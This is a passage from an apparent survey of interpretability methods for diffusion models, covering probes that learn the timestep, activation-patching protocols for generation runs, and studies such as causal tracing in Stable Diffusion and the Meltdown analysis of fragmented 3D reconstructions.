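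SAEs can scale to large diffusion models if researchers normalize the activations. Shabalin and colleagues' study doesn't show whether features keep their identity over time, because they trained most of their SAEs using images generated in a single step from pure noise. In some steering examples, they added one of these features in the first five of seven steps, but the effect may have come mainly from the first step. Huang and colleagues covered many noise levels in another version of FLUX. TIDE's reconstructions there raised the FID only from 10.09 to 10.13, but good reconstruction doesn't establish that features keep their identity.

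### Whether the network represents time

Image denoisers usually receive the timestep as an input, so finding it in their activations would not be surprising. Masked diffusion language models are a better test because many of them never receive it. In *Subliminal Clocks*, Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) studied two such models, LLaDA and Dream. For each layer, they trained a small MLP to predict progress, defined as the share of hidden tokens already filled in, from a single token's activation.

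The MLPs explained more than half of the variance in progress at every layer of LLaDA, and results for Dream were similar. Hidden tokens gave slightly better predictions than filled-in ones, but both worked. The attention layers could gather this information by comparing hidden and visible tokens, so each token's activation can reflect the state of the whole text.

To test whether the models use this signal, Rulli and colleagues divided progress into 100 levels and calculated the average activation m at each one. They then replaced the average for the current level with that for another:

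new activation = old activation − m(current) + m(target)

Near the end of the network, moving the activation toward a later level made the model's predictions more confident, and moving it toward an earlier level made them less confident. Random changes of the same length had no consistent effect on confidence and altered the predictions about half as much. For most layers, one direction accounted for over 90% of the variation between the averages, and edits limited to the top two directions worked about as well as full edits.

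Edits in early layers had little lasting effect. After a change at layer 6, the MLPs' estimates of progress drifted back toward their original values in later layers, which suggests that the network recalculates progress in those layers.

These experiments show that the models use something closely related to progress, though perhaps not progress itself. The averages include everything that tends to change as a text fills up, such as the amount of visible context and the certainty of the next words. Shifting an activation toward greater certainty would also make the model more confident.

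### How time can inflate a pooled probe

If an activation reveals the timestep, a probe trained on several steps together can use the timestep as a shortcut. Suppose a probe predicts whether an object's position is settled, which is true of 10% of states in the first half of generation and 90% in the second. A probe that only detects which half a state comes from will be right 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance on the pooled data. But within either half, it does no better than always giving the more common answer.

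A probe can't use the timestep to predict the label if every state in a run has the same label, such as "dog" for the finished image, and every run contributes the same steps. It may be able to when runs have different lengths. DiffusionGemma, for example, usually stops before its limit of 48 steps. If difficult prompts take longer, most of the late states will come from them, and a probe for answer quality could score well just by detecting that a run has gone on for a long time.

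A probe can infer the timestep from the activations even when it isn't given the timestep, as the results for LLaDA and Dream show. Subtracting the average activation at each timestep removes some of this information, but a nonlinear probe may still detect the timestep from the activations' spread. It is safer to score the probe separately at each timestep and compare it with one that receives only the timestep. Retraining the probe on labels shuffled within each timestep, as in the earlier control for text positions, also shows how much of its accuracy comes from time alone.

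## Whether the model uses what a probe can read

To find out whether a denoiser uses the information a probe finds, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the output changes accordingly. Patching results can contradict probing results even in a classifier, as Huang and Chang found with their counting network. The test is also harder to interpret in a diffusion model, because the remaining denoising steps come between the edit and the finished image.

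### What happens after an edit

An ordinary image denoiser keeps no memory between steps, so an edit to its activations affects the rest of the run only through the next noisy state. Later steps may correct or amplify the change. With a stochastic sampler, two runs can also end differently by chance, even without an edit.

The two-point dataset shows how much depends on timing. Take x = am, the average state of runs that end at +m, and push it towards the other point by half a standard deviation of the noise, to am − s/2. The chance that a stochastic sampler still ends at +m is

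P(+m given x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2amx / s²))

With r = am/s, the exponent is −2r² before the push. Afterwards it is −2am(am − s/2) / s², which equals r − 2r². The chances are therefore

before: 1 / (1 + exp(−2r²))

after: 1 / (1 + exp(r − 2r²))

| r | Before push | After push | Fall, stochastic sampler | Outcome, deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.5% | 48.0% | 2.5 points | Always changes |
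| 1 | 88.1% | 73.1% | 15.0 points | Never changes |
| 3 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | Under 0.0001 points | Never changes |

At r = 0.1, the push has little effect under the stochastic sampler because the noise added later mostly determines the outcome. At r = 3, it has almost no effect because the state stays well on its original side. The fall is largest, about 16.5 points, near r = 0.8.

An edit can fail at r = 3 even though the position of x affects the outcome. A push 12 times as large would take the state to −am and almost certainly reverse it. Under the deterministic sampler, only the sign of x matters, so the original push changes the outcome whenever r is below 0.5, and only then. The same edit at r = 0.1 can therefore look decisive or nearly useless, depending on the sampler.

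### A protocol for interventions

A sound experiment on a generation run would include these steps:

1. Choose two runs that differ in one respect, such as a word in the prompt, and give them the same seed and the same later noise.
2. Save the activations of one run. Repeat the other run many times, each time replacing the activation at a single layer and step.
3. Measure the outcome on the finished image, and record how much the clean estimate changes at the edited step.
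4. Repeat the successful edits with changes of the same size in other directions, and with activations from an unrelated run.
5. Copy activations in the opposite direction as well.
6. Test the best layer and step again on new seeds.

Sharing the later noise between pushed and unpushed runs greatly reduces the number of runs needed. At r = 0.1 in the two-point example, a pushed run and an unpushed run with separate later noise end at different points half the time. If they share the noise, each sampling step preserves their order, so only 2.5% of pairs end at different points, always in the direction of the push. For the fall to be twice its standard error, an experiment needs about 3,200 runs of each kind with separate noise, but only about 160 pairs with shared noise.

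If an edit to an activation does not change the finished image, measuring the clean estimate at that step helps to explain why. If the clean estimate does not change either, the denoiser probably makes little use of the activation at that step. If the clean estimate does change, later steps have undone that change. Guidance complicates the measurement of both the clean estimate and the finished image, because it multiplies any change in the prompt-conditioned prediction by w.

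Controls are necessary because almost any large disturbance can alter an image. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) uses similar controls in a language model. It copies activations between a correct and a false answer to the same prompt, in both directions. It also tests whether any correct-looking activation, or any change at all, would have the same effect.

The full grid takes a lot of compute. For a 24-block transformer sampled in 28 steps, it requires 672 patched runs. Even if each run starts from the saved state just before its edit, together they take 9,744 passes through the denoiser, compared with 28 for one ordinary image without guidance. Most researchers therefore test less. Yamamoto and colleagues, for example, replaced the components that their oracle had selected at all 28 steps together, so their experiment can't show when each component matters.

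### Causal tracing in text-to-image models

In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to locate what a text-to-image model uses. They adapted causal tracing, a form of activation patching from research on language models. For a prompt such as "a chair in the style of Van Gogh", they added noise to the vectors for "Van Gogh", so that Stable Diffusion no longer followed the prompt. They then replaced one layer's activations with those from the clean run at every denoising step, and used CLIP to measure how well the image matched the original prompt.

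In the U-Net, the layers that restored the image were scattered and differed by attribute. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions. In the text encoder, only the first self-attention layer, at the last word of the subject, restored all four attributes. Changing that layer's weights could also remove a style or update a fact, but the same edit failed in later self-attention layers.

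The U-Net results show that some layers can carry an attribute through to the image, but not where the attribute normally comes from. From the second step on, the clean run's activations also reflect the picture already forming in that run. A restored layer may therefore transfer the developing brushstrokes rather than knowledge of Van Gogh's style. Even when Basu and colleagues added noise to the whole prompt representation, restoring certain U-Net layers brought back something close to the original image. Restoring a layer at only one step per run, or from a clean run with another seed, would help distinguish these explanations.

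The text-encoder result comes from changing an input to the denoiser, because the encoder finishes processing the prompt before denoising begins.

In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found that the single location in the text encoder did not generalize to SDXL, which combines two text encoders, or to DeepFloyd, which uses a different kind. They instead gave a few neighbouring cross-attention layers the representation of another prompt, such as one that replaced the artist's name with "painting", and gave all the other layers the original prompt's.

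In Stable Diffusion 1.5, changing two layers was enough to remove a style. In SDXL, three of the 70 cross-attention layers controlled style, and a separate five controlled objects. In DeepFloyd, the location varied even between facts of the same kind, with different layers controlling the identity of the British monarch and that of the US president.

These results seem to conflict with the 2023 study, which found that cross-attention layers were mostly unimportant. Perhaps the style appears only if several of these layers receive the artist's name. Restoring one layer would then do little while the rest still received the corrupted prompt, but changing two in a run with the original prompt would remove the style. The 2024 experiment identifies the layers through which the prompt influences an attribute. It doesn't test whether the denoiser uses the representation of that attribute that a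 probe would find in its image activations.

### Switching the prompt partway through

Neither study by Basu and colleagues tested individual steps. Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, studied timing by changing the whole prompt during a run. For example, they might start with "a realistic photo of a person" and switch to "a realistic photo of an old person" at a chosen step. They then asked a vision-language model whether the finished image showed an old person. The concept insertion success for that step is the share of successes over 100 seeds. They excluded seeds that produced the concept without a switch.

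Style, weather, season and colour generally required an early switch across five models and about 800 combinations of concept and setting. Age and gender could change until about the middle of the run, and accessories could often change later. In SDXL, half the attempts to add an accessory succeeded when the switch came, on average, 59% of the way through the run. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, the figure was 47%. But the models have different noise schedules, so the same fraction of a run may correspond to different amounts of noise.

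The setting also affected how late an object could be added. A horse had to be added to a living room earlier in generation than a cat did, presumably because a horse is harder to reconcile with a half-formed living room.

Prompt switching tests something different from forking, which keeps the prompt the same. A new prompt pushes the image in a new direction at every remaining step, so it can change something that was already settled. Being able to add glasses halfway through therefore doesn't show that the run might have produced them under the original prompt.

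The difference is clearer when concepts are removed. When Sammani and colleagues started with the concept in the prompt and then switched to the neutral version, removal stopped working much earlier than insertion had. They suggest that the original prompt primes the model towards the concept. The neutral prompt also does little to steer the model away from it, since an image of an old person still matches a prompt for a person.

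These experiments show when the denoiser still responds to its text input, but not which activations represent age or glasses, or whether the denoiser uses the information that a probe found in them. Answering those questions requires edits inside the network, such as Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg's edits to object outlines and depth, or the stage-by-stage edits of Tinaz and colleagues.

### A failure traced to one layer and step

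*Meltdown* (Plattner, Paischer and colleagues, 2026) makes the most thorough use of patching on a generation run. It studies WaLa and Make-a-Shape, two diffusion transformers that reconstruct a 3D surface from a sparse set of points on it. Moving the points very slightly along the surface could break the output into hundreds of pieces. The researchers searched for such movements in WaLa and found them for 89.9% of 1,030 scanned household objects.

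The failure suits patching because it is easy to measure by counting the connected pieces in the finished surface. For the main experiments, Plattner and colleagues placed 400 evenly spread points on a sphere and gradually moved them to less regular positions, running WaLa with the same initial noise each time. WaLa returned one sphere at first, then abruptly switched to a cloud of fragments.

WaLa has 32 blocks, numbered 0 to 31, and ran for eight denoising steps. Information about the points enters each block through cross-attention and through a layer that rescales the activations, which gives 32 × 8 × 2 = 512 places to patch. Plattner and colleagues copied the activation at each place from a healthy run into a failing one. Only patching the output of the cross-attention layer in block 4 at the first step restored a single connected surface. They found the same location with both DDIM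 and DDPM sampling.

They then extended the search to 19 activations in every block at every step, or 4,864 patches for each of three seeds. Some patches replaced the entire residual stream between two blocks. The others replaced a single component's activation and reconnected the surface at only eight of the 256 combinations of block and step. At block 4 in the first step, the repaired sphere was as accurate as a healthy one. The other seven combinations, all in the first or last block at later steps, produced slightly smaller and less regular spheres.

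Within the first step, replacing the whole residual stream at any point before the end of block 3 had no effect. Replacing it as it entered block 4 repaired the surface, and so did replacing only the cross-attention output in block 4. In later blocks, the repair required replacing the whole residual stream, which indicates that the stream was carrying the signal forward by then.

### Testing the direction of the change

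A successful patch might work only because it disturbs the activation. To test this, Plattner and colleagues calculated the difference between the failing and healthy activations and found the directions in which it was largest. Over 100 seeds, removing the difference along the top five directions repaired no runs. Removing it along the top ten repaired 76 runs, and removing it along the top 20 repaired all 100.

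They compared this with edits of the same size that used random directions outside the main ones, shrank the whole activation or added Gaussian noise. They also tried keeping only the activation's own strongest directions, although that edit wasn't matched in size. None of these controls repaired any of 3,200 runs, which is good evidence that the edit's direction matters. The controls don't show whether the activation from a healthy run on a different shape would have worked as well.

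Setting the cross-attention output to zero, a larger change than the matched ones, also reconnected WaLa's surface. The model evidently doesn't need this output, because information about the points reaches it by many other routes. The patch therefore seems to work by removing a harmful signal, and need not add anything the model lacked.

In Make-a-Shape, which has only eight cross-attention layers, deleting the corresponding output reduced the number of runs that gave a connected surface from 25 to 8 out of 100. Keeping the output's five or ten strongest directions and removing the rest raised the number to 99. Deletion alone would have suggested that the activations in the two models play opposite roles, although in both models the output contained something that contributed to the failure.

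### When the reverse patch fails

Plattner and colleagues repeated all 4,864 patches in the opposite direction, copying activations from a failing run into a healthy one. Copying the cross-attention output of a block now had no effect at any step, even from block 4. Replacing the whole residual stream after block 4 in the first step did break the surface.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe this asymmetry for components that can each produce the correct result alone. Here the other layers and the seven remaining steps still receive the healthy points and can correct the error. Intervening on the activation in block 4 is therefore effective, but that activation alone is not enough to cause the failure. Plattner and colleagues accept that several parts of the network may produce the failure together.

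### Evidence of branching

The abrupt change from sphere to fragments resembles the splitting of one peak into two that Raya and Ambrogioni describe. Plattner and colleagues looked for such a split in 1,000 runs from different seeds, using points 40% of the way from the regular to the irregular positions. They projected the noisy states onto the line between the average sphere and the average fragmented output. Using a statistical test, they found no evidence against a single peak at the start or after the first step, but rejected a single peak after the second step (p = 0.0045) and every later one.

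On this account, the activation in block 4 shifts the state slightly during the first step, and the later split turns that shift into a large difference. The order of events fits this account, and so does the failure of patches at block 4 during the last two steps. But the test uses a single line chosen from the final outcomes, and finding no evidence of two peaks doesn't prove that there is only one.

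Other results from the same setting fit the branching account less well. None of the 100 unedited control runs produced a sphere, so it is unclear how large the group of spheres among the 1,000 runs could have been. The researchers also added noise at each of the eight steps in turn. If the runs were close to a boundary between two outcomes, some of this noise should have pushed them across it, but none of the 96 runs became a sphere. Runs at this setting may lie further from the boundary than the branching account suggests.

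### A measure that tracks the failure without causing it

Plattner and colleagues also looked for a single number that could warn of the failure. They decomposed the cross-attention output Y into directions with strengths σ_i, its singular values, and calculated the spectral entropy:

H(Y) = −Σ p_i log p_i, where p_i = σ_i² / Σ σ_j²

The entropy is low when a few directions dominate and high when the strength is spread over many. It rose smoothly as the points became less regular, and patching in the healthy activation kept it low. This held for different shapes and seeds, which made entropy look like a possible cause. The edits with 20 directions tested that idea:

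| Edit to the failing activation | Entropy afterwards | Runs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the main difference from the healthy run | 1.613 | 100 of 100 |
| Shrink the whole activation | 1.639 | 0 of 100 |
| Keep only its own strongest directions | 1.582 | 0 of 100 |
| Change random directions | 1.779 | 0 of 300 |
| Add Gaussian noise | 1.884 | 0 of 300 |

Shrinking leaves the entropy unchanged, so 1.639 is also the value before any edit. The successful edit barely lowered the entropy. Keeping only the strongest directions lowered it further but repaired nothing, so reducing the entropy to the level of a successful repair is not enough to produce one.

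The researchers' practical remedy, PowerRemap, concentrates the activation in its strongest directions, and it reconnected 98.3% of the failed household objects in WaLa. But at the setting they used, a direction that starts 10% weaker than the strongest ends up with less than 0.01% of its strength, so the remedy removes most of the activation's content. Deleting all of that content also reconnects the surface in WaLa, so PowerRemap's success is weak evidence about the role of entropy.

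A probe given only the entropy could predict the failure well on new runs, because high entropy and failure occur together in ordinary data. The probe's score would not show that an edit can lower the entropy and still leave the surface in pieces. Testing on more held-out runs wouldn't help, since they would contain the same correlation. Finding out whether the entropy causes the failure or only predicts it requires an edit that changes the entropy separately from the harmful directions.

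A failed probe can also lead someone to conclude wrongly that a model has discarded information. The unevenness of the input points predicted the failure very accurately, but a linear regression on the encoder's output could not recover the researchers' measure of unevenness. This may be partly because unevenness varied over several orders of magnitude and the researchers did not put it on a logarithmic scale. From the regression alone, someone could have concluded that the encoder had discarded the information that predicted the failure. But a linear probe on the same output did predict it, ranking a failing set of points above a healthy one at least 97% of the time.
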